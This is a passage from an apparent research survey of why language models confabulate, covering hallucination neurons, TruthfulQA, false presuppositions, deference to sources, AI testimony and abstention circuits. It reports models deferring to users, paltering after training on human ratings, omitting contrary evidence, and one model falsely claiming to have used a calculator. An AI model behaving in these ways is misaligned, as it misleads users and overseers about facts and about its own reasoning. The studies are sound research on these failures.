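Two other results are harder to explain this way. Most models did worse on questions asked in the reverse direction, but not when they only had to choose the right answer from a list. Similarly, people sometimes can't think of a name but recognise it at once. Thinking also helped much more when the fact was encoded in the weights. In models designed to think before answering, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

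These facts need no chain of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps models retrieve facts they have already stored. This complicates the case for faulty inference, because a model that corrects an error by reasoning first may have originally made a bad inference, or may have just needed more computation to retrieve a fact.

For well-documented facts, then, failed recall is a common cause of error in strong models, and the memory framing describes it well. But Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects. The framing fits much less well when the training text never contained the fact or the model never learned it, because the model then has nothing to recall and its error is answering at all.

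### Hallucination neurons

If confabulation had a single internal cause, the same parts of a model should be active whenever it occurs. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts among the neurons (single units inside an MLP) of six models. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to trivia questions using as few neurons as possible, and it needed fewer than one in a thousand.

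The probe identified 70% to 84% of cases correctly on new trivia questions and 66% to 76% on biomedical ones. On questions about invented things, such as who manufactures "volor pri octacap", its accuracy was 72% to 97% in five of the six models. In the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, it did worse than a probe that used random neurons.

When the researchers amplified these neurons, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers under pressure and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues therefore link the neurons to over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when that means saying something false. If they are right, the neurons have more to do with whether a model answers than with its memory.

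In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether such neurons work across subjects. They asked five models, each with 3 to 8 billion weights, 1,000 questions in each of six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and flaws in computer code. They trained a separate probe for each domain and tried it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, which is only slightly better than guessing. In one model, a probe trained on code scored only 0.210 on moral questions, so its predictions were usually the wrong way round. Probes transferred better between law and science, scoring about 0.7 in both directions.

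Vaddi and Vaddi offer three explanations. Models may store knowledge of different subjects in different neurons, in which case the probes detect failures in separate parts of memory. Models may also use different reasoning mechanisms for different subjects, or their confidence may be miscalibrated in different ways for different subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi favour the first two explanations, partly because law and science both involve structured reasoning, but their data can't show which is correct.

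A simpler explanation is that a probe that learned to spot wrong trivia answers may have had nothing comparable to detect in the other tasks. Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a wrong choice in a multiple-choice science test or a wrong judgement about whether financial news was positive. Most of their domains do not test recall of facts as trivia does, and the question formats also differ. Code is a particularly poor test of transfer because its probes barely worked on code itself, but without it the averages are still 0.82 within a domain and 0.59 across domains.

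Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested only factual questions in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using sets drawn from general trivia, biomedicine and web searches. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe trained on any one set performed better than chance on the other two, with AUROCs between 0.626 and 0.868. Yet no neuron was part of all three probes, apparently because many neurons carry almost the same information and the training method picks among them more or less arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons it picked, 19 were strongly correlated with others it left out. Failures of factual recall may therefore share an internal signal even though no particular neurons are responsible for it.

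The evidence that these neurons cause false answers is weak. Vaddi and Vaddi switched them off and found almost no change in the error rate. When Cavus and colleagues did the same, accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, whereas removing a cause of error should raise it. However, they counted refusals as incorrect, so the model may have abstained slightly more often. More frequent abstention would fit the neurons' link to over-compliance, but they did not report refusals separately.

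### Do models confabulate as patients do?

*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) tries to measure Kopelman's two forms in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It measures how confidently the model delivers an answer by its uncertainty about each token, storytelling by the amount of elaboration, and failed self-monitoring by the gap between stated and actual confidence. An automatic classifier based on these measures agreed fairly well with human labels on 50 examples ($\kappa = 0.71$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

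The study covered 200 answers to trivia questions. With reasoning switched off, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted all of them and got 17% right, but it confabulated on 66%. The classifier labelled 29% of the answers as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked. The model went from usually refusing to usually making things up, which would look like a modest improvement if only accuracy were measured. The result resembles what Schnider and colleagues suspected about provoked confabulation, that patients who search their memory harder recall more but also produce more false memories.

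The label "spontaneous" is misleading, though, because every item was a direct question, so every false answer was provoked in the ordinary sense. The study treats confident, elaborate answers as spontaneous, but Schnider and colleagues had already criticised such descriptions as arbitrary, since a patient can volunteer a short, dull falsehood. Reasoning also tends to make a model write more, which could raise its elaboration score whatever the state of its memory.

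Agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, come closer to acting on false memories. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined agents based mainly on GPT-3.5 that wrote notes after each failed attempt at a task and read them before the next. One agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, and it kept pursuing that task even though every new attempt began with the correct instructions. But these false memories were in the notes, not in the model's weights. They were also rarely the main obstacle, since deleting the notes let agents solve only two of the 16 tasks on which they had kept repeating them.

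The analogy with patients is weakest on the idea that both fill gaps in memory, though this seems the most obvious similarity. Schnider and colleagues tested whether patients do this by asking them about things that don't exist, such as "Princess Lolita" and a place called "Premont". The patients who confabulated were no more inclined to answer than the others. The clinical evidence is mixed, since Kopelman's patient C did confabulate more than usual on questions about his past that people would normally answer with "I don't know". But the small Gemma model that Galeone and colleagues tested invented answers about most fake entities, which suggests that answering without any relevant memory is far more typical of models than of patients.

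The content of the errors differs too. C's false memories were mostly parts of his own life that he had placed in the wrong decade, and Pantsar and Fabry point out that a model has no such past. C, who had lived through a change of government and lost track of it, named a former prime minister as the current one. A model may make the same mistake, but it may do so because its training text ended before the change.

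Some writers have borrowed other terms from the psychology of memory. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, asked the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2 to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and then to cite a source. The model cited a paper that does not exist. They call this source amnesia, a term for when people remember a fact but not where they learned it. The comparison only partly fits, because the model probably learned about detritivores from many texts and may never have had a single source to forget.

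## Does the model repeat false testimony, or give it?

Most of what a model has learned comes from people's writing, and some of those people were wrong, so even a model with a perfect memory would repeat their errors. A chatbot can also tell its users something false when nobody misinformed it. Experiments show a good deal about how models receive testimony, but whether models can give it depends partly on what telling someone something requires, which philosophers dispute.

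### Falsehoods learned from people

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to test for imitative falsehoods, which they define as false answers that are likely given the training text. Some people answer these questions wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin, Hilton and Evans contrast this with GPT-3's answer to 1241 × 123, which was 14,812 instead of 152,643. GPT-3 got this wrong because it had not learned to multiply, not because of a popular misconception.

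The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. The first figure is higher partly because Lin and colleagues counted "no comment" as true. However, they had also dropped many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which made the test harder for it than ordinary questions would be. The human score of 94% came from one person with internet access.

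Larger models were generally less truthful, and the largest one in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same wording, so the wording was probably not the cause. A model that predicts human text better also reproduces common misconceptions better. The smallest GPT-3 answered the question about the mirror with only "You smash a mirror" and didn't mention bad luck.

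Some imitated falsehoods did not begin as false testimony. GPT-3 also claimed that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories and were not a report on real machines. *DISCO* (2025), which describes a revised, 791-question version of the test, mentions that models often answer "Gillette" when asked who makes the objectively best razor, probably because of advertising slogans. A human reader can usually tell a story or an advertisement from a report, so the fault in these cases lies at least partly with the receiver.

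TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Its questions have been public since 2021, so a recent model may have seen the answers in training, and a high score would be weak evidence of truthfulness. Later studies put the falsehood in the prompt, where researchers can control it.

### Falsehoods supplied by the user

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They put each claim into five queries that assumed its truth to different degrees. For the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack, the mildest query would ask whether it can, and the strongest would demand an article with evidence that it does.

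Six models that reasoned before answering left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged, and 37% to 70% when the demands were strongest. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points, and for Qwen 3 8B part of the benefit came from rejecting more claims in general, whether true or false. When it reasoned, it rejected more false claims (67.2%, up from 54.7%) but accepted fewer true ones (69.8%, down from 76.8%).

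These figures probably overstate how often models accept false claims as true. Two of the five queries ask for an article supporting the claim, and a ghostwriter can write one without believing it. The scoring also counted neutral answers to false claims as failures.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) isolates the effect of phrasing more cleanly. It paired each of 25 facts with a matching falsehood, phrased each falsehood in five ways, and gave the resulting 125 prompts to Minerva-7B. The model gave 29 wrong answers (23%), mostly when the prompt presupposed the falsehood, taking it for granted without stating it. Because every fact appeared in all five forms, harder facts can't explain the difference. People also find presuppositions harder to challenge than open claims, because objecting means interrupting the conversation to dispute something nobody has explicitly said.

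### How models weigh sources

A good hearer believes some sources more readily than others. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested whether a short note could make models change correct answers to trivia questions. The note attributed a different answer to "the verified source". In seven of the eight models, all but Gemini-3.1-Pro, it overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and the "verified" wording had the most.

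Deferring to a verified source is often sensible, and a person who half-remembered the answer might do the same. But the only evidence that this source had been verified was the word "verified". Most models also deferred more to the source than to a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer.

The two kinds of deference seem to have partly separate causes. Kumar and Chopra found a direction in each model's internal activity for endorsement by a source and another for endorsement by a user. Removing the source direction from Qwen3.5 lowered its agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 percentage points and with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the user direction lowered agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and with wrong users by 41.6. Training a model to disagree with users who are wrong may therefore not make it any less likely to accept false claims from a web page.

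In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) used nearly 670,000 trials to test whether 13 models could tell reliable sources from ones that only sound authoritative. They asked a question with a numerical answer $T$, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984, and recorded the model's first answer, $P_1$. They then told the model that a named news site gave the answer as $C$, which was $T$ multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and recorded its new answer, $P_2$. The 132 sites varied separately in reliability and popularity.

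The size of the model's change of mind is $\Delta = |P_1 - P_2|$. Source discernment is the rank correlation between $\Delta$ and the site's reliability, so a model that ignored reliability would score 0. Truth discernment is the correlation between $\Delta$ and the improvement on offer,

$$I = |P_1 - T| - |C - T|$$

If the true value is 40, the model's first answer is 30 and the site's figure is 80, then $I = 10 - 40 = -30$, and the model would be more accurate if it ignored the site. Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured how often a model kept a correct first answer when a site contradicted it.

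| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

Newer and larger models were better at resisting false claims but no better at telling good sources from bad ones. The correlations mix questions with very different scales, which could hide a real effect. But when Ashkinaze and colleagues compared two sites making the same claim about the same question, the more reliable site produced the larger change only 51% to 52% of the time. Popularity had about twice the influence of reliability, though both effects were tiny.

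When prompted to rate each source before answering again, the models gave ratings that had a correlation of 0.41 with the sites' published scores, and their changes of answer had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings. So models have some information about the sites' reputations but seldom use it unprompted.

Models are better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones when the prompt contains the sources' records. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, invented a village where two men forecast the level of the river for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. Six models then rated new claims on a scale from 0 to 100. All of them gave a new river forecast more credence when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did, by 15.5 to 41.1 points. The difference was 19.3 points for GPT-5, which had barely distinguished reliable news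 sites from unreliable ones.

Five of the models extended this trust to claims about hidden natural causes, such as that conditions in the goat pens were causing a fever. The better record added 18 to 30 points to their ratings of these claims, but at most 6 for spiritual claims, such as that spirits of the burial ground were to blame. This may be because the models gave spiritual claims almost no credence to begin with, so Guan had them answer as villagers who believed in spirits. This raised the starting ratings, but the gap remained in four of the five models and closed only in Qwen3.5-27B. A careful hearer also limits an expert's authority to related subjects, so this is mostly to the models' credit.

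Another of Guan's experiments used vague spiritual statements that other researchers had written to sound profound and mean nothing. People gave the statements more credit when they were attributed to a scientist than to a spiritual leader (4.34 against 3.69 on a seven-point scale). The models preferred the spiritual leader in ten of twelve comparisons, but mostly switched to the scientist when Guan rewrote the nonsense in the vocabulary of physics. They seem to have judged whether the words suited the speaker, which doesn't indicate whether the words are true.

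### Details that no source stated

Repetition can't explain a false answer that nobody had given before. DeepSeek-V3's false birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai are most likely answers of this kind, and *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives an even clearer example. In October 2024, a commercial chatbot told a user that it was 3:47 PM in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that the chatbot had no live data, it apologised and agreed. No text in its training could have recorded the time of that conversation.

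A model that gives the same false answer every time may be repeating its training text, but it may also have invented the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper from his field, and it could give that answer consistently without having read it anywhere. Searching the training text is a better test. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, did this for small open models' statements about their own consciousness. The standard denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used in post-training. Nobody can settle whether the denial is true, but its origin is fairly clear. The finding also shows that a repeated statement may come from the developer rather than the web. Outsiders can't run this search on most commercial chatbots because their training text is secret.

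Sometimes a model does both, repeating a user's false claim and inventing evidence for it. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which two models had supported false claims, and found invented evidence in about 12% of them. Nearly all of that 12% were replies to users who had asked for an evidence-based article.

### What telling someone something requires

If nobody misinformed the model, any false testimony must be its own. Testimony normally consists of assertions, and a speaker can produce a declarative sentence without asserting anything. As Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots*, someone can say "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" just to test a microphone. Philosophers have proposed that a speaker must also understand the sentence, be able to believe it, intend to say it, keep track of what the hearer thinks, and answer to the norms of assertion. Critics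 deny that chatbots meet any of these conditions.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reduce the requirements to two. First, the speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that their purpose is to be true or informative. A base model fails this test because its outputs only have to be likely continuations, but a model trained to be correct may pass. Second, the people the speaker deals with must be able to sanction it. They must keep track of its credibility, it must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for it.

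Chatbots arguably meet every condition except the last. Users learn how far to trust them, and training on human ratings adjusts them. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a chatbot has interests that a loss of credibility could harm. They compare it to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report bad readings. Nobody would say that the thermometer asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it.

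How often a chatbot is wrong depends on whether criticism changes its behaviour, not on whether it minds losing credibility. A human expert who is caught guessing loses standing, which discourages guessing. A chatbot faces no such penalty unless its developers build one into training, and most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined deduct nothing for a wrong guess.

Others accept a weaker form of machine testimony. Freiman and Miller call a machine's output quasi-testimony if its makers designed it to resemble testimony and it conforms to a norm similar to those that govern testimony. They ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing in the same way. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also defends AI testimony but finds this intermediate category unnecessary.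 The definition of quasi-testimony also covers the date stamp on a photograph, so it misses most of what distinguishes a chatbot.

Williams and Bayne propose "proto-assertion" instead. A toddler who says "zoo!" when asked about their day is doing something like asserting that they went to the zoo, even if they only partly understand the word and have no reputation to protect. Williams and Bayne think chatbots are in a similar in-between position, though with different strengths and weaknesses. Unlike the thermometer, a chatbot can defend a claim, withdraw it, and switch between reporting and telling a story. This view usefully divides an all-or-nothing question into several smaller ones, some of which researchers can test.

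On the instrument view, a chatbot tells people things only as a clock does. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that human speakers pass on knowledge through a kind of respect, because they take the hearer's purpose into account and try to get things right for them. We owe this respect to anyone who shows it to us. Since we don't owe it to chatbots, they can't be showing it to us, so they don't assert anything and are at best like reliable clocks. The weak point is the claim that we don't owe chatbots this respect. Someone who thinks chatbots do take a user's purposes into account could conclude instead that we owe it to them.

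In practice, few people treat a chatbot like a clock. Petruzella (2025) observes in *The Inconsistency Critique* that users argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive. People may check whether a thermometer is accurate, but they don't argue with it or question its honesty. This is evidence only about users, who may be mistaken about what they are dealing with. The experiments on deference are a more serious problem for the comparison, because they show that a chatbot can change its answer when the user claims to be an expert, while a thermometer's reading doesn't depend on what its user claims.

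### Are chatbots bullshitting?

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater accept that chatbots produce something like speech but deny that this speech aims at the truth. They summarise their case in a Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter, in Harry Frankfurt's sense, doesn't care what is true. Hicks and his co-authors argue that this describes chatbots whether or not they have intentions. A chatbot without intentions doesn't intend to say what is true, and one with intentions aims to produce convincing, humanlike text. They conclude that a chatbot is bullshitting even when what it says is true.

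Hicks and his co-authors distinguish two forms of bullshit, a distinction *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also uses. Soft bullshit is indifference to truth. Hard bullshit adds an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's aims, as when a student who hasn't done the reading tries to sound as if they have. They are confident that chatbots produce the soft kind and argue more tentatively for the hard kind.

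The first half of their argument proves very little, because anything without intentions is indifferent to truth in this sense, including a thermometer, whose readings may still be very accurate. They reply that a chatbot, unlike a rock, produces text that looks as if it is meant to be true. But that makes their complaint one about how the text appears to readers, and it no longer explains why some of the text is false.

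The second half depends on how developers train the model. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) defines bullshitting as answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. By this definition, models can bullshit, but they don't have to if they have suitable guardrails. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal to name a sport for the unknown Michael Batkin is hard to describe as bullshit, since something in the model checked whether the name was familiar before it answered. Its answer about Karpathy got past the same check and fits Fisher's definition better.

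The Scientific American article is out of date in saying there is little reason to think a chatbot's outputs are connected to any internal representation. Williams and Bayne cite work by Marks and Tegmark, who found directions in the activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

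Post-training does not always reduce the problem. *Machine Bullshit* measures indifference to truth with a "Bullshit Index" and reports that training on human ratings is associated with more indifference and more paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. *The Polite Liar* gives a likely reason: human raters reward answers that sound helpful and confident. Training for correctness and training for approval can conflict, so whether a chatbot is indifferent to truth depends partly on how its developers train it.

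Even where the label fits, it doesn't help us tell which answers to doubt. If a chatbot is bullshitting both when it names the capital of France and when it names a stranger's birthday, bullshitting can't explain why only the birthday is wrong. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) adds that the label doesn't fit everything a chatbot writes. Nobody expects an apology, such as the one about the time in Tokyo, to track the truth as a statement should. The thesis is most useful as a warning that a true answer may also have been a guess.

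### Incompetent or insincere?

Human testimony can fail through incompetence, as with the stopped watch, or through insincerity, as with a lie. For a model, incompetence would mean that nothing in its weights or prompt supports the right answer, or that it fails to retrieve the information that does. Insincerity would mean that the model's processing favours one answer and its output gives another.

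On the surface, the imitated falsehoods in TruthfulQA look like incompetence, because a model that has absorbed a superstition resembles a person who sincerely believes it. Minerva-7B's errors look more like insincerity. In 25 of the 29, researchers could read the true answer in the model's internal activity while it stated the false one. The model could also have been going along with a mistaken user.

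The evidence from reasoning models is easier to read. In 57% of the 240 failures that Sathyanathan and colleagues examined, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning before it supported the false claim. In 43%, it selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented the facts. A person who did this on purpose would be misleading their reader. But a model's written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of how it reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. Lying in the usual sense also requires an intention to deceive, which none of these studies tested for.

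The false birthday involves incompetence. It was also insincere if the model had some internal signal that it was guessing. A speaker who knows they are guessing only needs to admit it, but one who is unaware of their ignorance needs better information.

### Testimony, instrument reading or guess

If a chatbot tells a visitor that a museum closes at six, and the visitor takes this as testimony, they will want to know how the chatbot knows and whether it stands by its answer. Such questions work fairly well on people, because someone who has just read the sign will usually stick to what they said, but they work less well on chatbots. In the experiments with news sites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up nearly half of its correct answers when a source contradicted it. The visitor therefore can't conclude that an answer was wrong because the chatbot changed it, and should look for a source they can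 check themselves.

Testimony also gives the hearer someone to hold responsible. On one view, a machine speaks for its owner as a child sent to buy flour speaks for their father. Williams and Bayne object that nobody vouches for the answers of a general-purpose chatbot. The comparison works better when an organisation adopts the output as its own, as when a police department issues traffic fines through an AI system. If the museum runs the chatbot and endorses its answers, the visitor receives the museum's testimony. Hicks and his co-authors worry that calling the errors "hallucinations" moves the blame from companies and users to the program.

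A visitor who treats the chatbot's answer as an instrument reading will ask how often it is right about opening hours. Its overall accuracy rate is no help, because the same model can be very accurate about capitals and very inaccurate about dissertation titles. The visitor should also ask a neutral question, since a leading one such as "why does it close at six?" may affect the answer. Above all, a reading has to depend on what it measures. Šekrst takes a similar condition from the study of testimony, where a speaker gives evidence about the weather only if the weather is one of the reasons she spoke. A closing time from the museum's current web page meets this condition, but a birthday the model never learned is no better as evidence than a reading from a thermometer with a disconnected sensor.

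A visitor who treats the answer as a guess will use it to decide what to check. This makes sense when checking is easy, as it is for a closing time or for GPT-4's claim that 9677 is 13 × 745. It is much less useful when the visitor can't check, or when a wrong answer could hurt someone. The visitor may need more than one of these attitudes for a single reply, because the closing time may come from a page the chatbot has just retrieved, while the name of the museum's founder in the next sentence is a guess.

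## Can a model tell that it does not know?

A speaker who knows they are guessing can avoid an error by admitting it. If a language model likewise has an internal signal that it lacks a fact and answers anyway, the fault lies in what the model puts into words, and its developer could correct that fault without teaching the model new facts.

Being able to "tell" could mean three things, though. A probe might detect the model's ignorance from its internal activity, that information might affect whether the model answers, and the model might be able to report it when asked. Each can be true without the next. In the experiments on known and unknown names, some models used familiarity to decide whether to answer, but a model can recognise a name and still lack the fact in question.

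### The choice between answering and abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens inside a model when it answers a question it should decline. They measured its preference from the scores for the next token, before it had written anything. They divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Insufficient evidence", and all the others. If $a^*$ is the highest-scoring abstention token and $c^*$ the highest-scoring token of any other kind, the commit-abstain margin for a prompt $x$ is

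$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

A positive margin favours answering. Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on one question with no definite answer. At a temperature of 1, that makes the top answering token about 26 times as likely as the top abstention token, because $e^{3.25} \approx 26$. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the models would answer or abstain.

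The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. In KUQ, the unanswerable questions have no definite answer. In SQuAD 2.0, they come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and in MuSiQue, they require several documents, one of which is missing.

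The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. So the models' internal activity carries information about whether a question is answerable. Yet the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by giving every attention head and MLP a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its output. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training in two ways, once with pressure to open all the gates and once with pressure to close them. An irrelevant component's gate follows the pressure. They called a component commitment-promoting if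 its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. Together these components form the commit-abstain circuit, which made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

The commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier than the abstention components. Over the first 80% of the layers, the push towards answering grew even on questions that the model went on to decline. It then fell sharply on those questions, but on questions the model wrongly answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers. The researchers conclude that models build up a commitment to answer, which later signals are often too weak to overturn. When they multiplied the output of the commitment components by ten, wrongful abstentions almost disappeared. When they multiplied the output of the abstention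 components by as much as 1,000, the model still answered many unanswerable questions.

The comparison to a strong accelerator and a weak brake is too simple, because the labels describe how a component's contribution differs between the two kinds of question, not whether it pushes towards answering or abstaining. When the researchers removed the commitment components, switches from abstaining to answering far outnumbered the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%), whereas removing an accelerator should have the opposite effect.

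The models erred both by answering and by declining. On held-out questions, the margin favoured answering 29.6% of the unanswerable ones and declining 32.0% of the answerable ones. Moderately strengthening the abstention components cut the first figure to 19.7% but raised the second to 41.5%, so the total number of errors barely changed. A larger problem seems to be that the final scores lose some of the information in the components, since a small classifier that took their contributions as separate inputs made better decisions.

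### Unanswerable questions and missing facts

The question about Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday has an answer, which DeepSeek-V3 apparently lacked, so it is not unanswerable in this sense. Nguyen and colleagues say that their study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, and their benchmarks may measure a different ability. Two of the three benchmarks supply text, so a model can notice that the answer is missing by comparing the question with the text, without any information about what its own weights contain. A model may recognize a question with no definite answer from its wording, for instance if the question is about the distant future.

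Kazei designed a set of 784 questions to deal with this problem. Some are about events after the models' training data ended, and others are about well-known or obscure earlier events. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all about the later events. Nearly every question about those events names a year. The model declined none of the 296 questions about earlier events, although it got 156 of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Its refusals seem to depend more on the date in the question than on whether it has the fact, which would not show much self-knowledge.

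Kazei also checked whether probes detect anything that isn't obvious from the question. For each probe, Kazei trained rival classifiers on only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe trained to predict whether the answer would be correct beat the best rival by at most 3 percentage points and did worse than the rival on obscure questions, so high accuracy alone would have been misleading.

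The probe did better on Llama 3.2 3B, beating the best rival by 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of trivia questions. When Kazei trained the probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. This is some of the best evidence that a model can carry a general sign that it lacks an ordinary fact. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers had trained it to decline questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly, whereas the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe nothing similar. That may explain the difference, but a comparison of three models can't establish it.

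### Ignorance, ambiguity and refusal

Models also refuse dangerous requests and ask for clarification of ambiguous ones. If the same mechanism produces both these responses and abstentions, an abstention is weaker evidence that the model has detected that it does not know the answer.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared abstention due to missing knowledge, ambiguity and harm, mainly in Qwen3-4B. They wrote pairs of prompts that share a template and differ only in whether the model has a reason to abstain. For missing knowledge, they asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. For ambiguity, they removed the year from a question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale*, a title that several films share. For harm, they paired requests for tutorials on picking a front-door lock and on planning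 meals.

For each type, subtracting the model's average activity on 64 answerable prompts from its average on their 64 partners gave an abstention direction. Adding a multiple of this direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions of the same size had no systematic effect.

Changing one direction could also affect cases associated with another. When asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the model first reasoned that it did not recall such a character. Subtracting the *harm* direction, which weakened its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, caused it to confabulate an answer, that Emily Lacey played her. Neither the character nor the actress exists. The effects were uneven, since changing the ambiguity direction affected abstention about missing knowledge but not refusals of harmful requests.

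The directions overlapped little. The cosine similarity was 0.190 (an angle of about 79 degrees) between missing knowledge and harm, 0.163 between missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.092 between ambiguity and harm.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a much closer relationship between the two kinds of refusal. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts, each with one prompt to be refused for lack of knowledge, one to be refused for safety, and an answerable version of each. In six models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. A probe trained on safety refusals identified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly.

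Prompt selection probably explains much of the difference. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models refused both prompts that called for refusal and answered the two prompts paired with them. Their directions therefore capture the difference between refusing and answering, which the two kinds of refusal share. Itai and colleagues chose prompts by content rather than by how the model responded, so their directions may contain more of the reason for abstaining. Son and colleagues also reported the layer where the two directions were most alike.

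A wide angle between two directions doesn't prove that their mechanisms are separate either. Kazei used three different methods to find three directions for refusal in Qwen3-1.7B. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet steering the model along any of them turned most confabulations into the opening words of a refusal. Most likely, ignorance, ambiguity and danger trigger partly separate signals that feed into a shared tendency to decline.

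It is less clear when the decision to abstain happens. Son and colleagues think models first commit to refusing and then specify the grounds in later layers, with the shared direction strongest a quarter to halfway through. But in the experiments on the commit-abstain margin, the move towards abstention came mostly in the last 20% of layers. Son and colleagues used prompts that every model refuses, which are easy cases, and the decision may come later in hard ones.

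### "Shameless guesses"

The blogger Scott Alexander argues that models know when they are guessing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), he compares them to a student in an exam. As a student, he guessed on multiple-choice questions, where a guess could only help. But he was too embarrassed to answer a history question with "John Smith", or to invent a whole essay on the cotton gin with a made-up historian as its source, even though either had a tiny chance of improving his mark.

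Alexander argues that we should expect models to confabulate, because they feel no embarrassment and their training rewards successful guesses without punishing failed ones. He thinks they sometimes don't because post-training reduces confabulation to a level that companies find acceptable. He first planned to call the post "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends persuaded him that a model with no better answer than "John Smith" is giving its best guess, not lying, even though it knows the guess is probably wrong.

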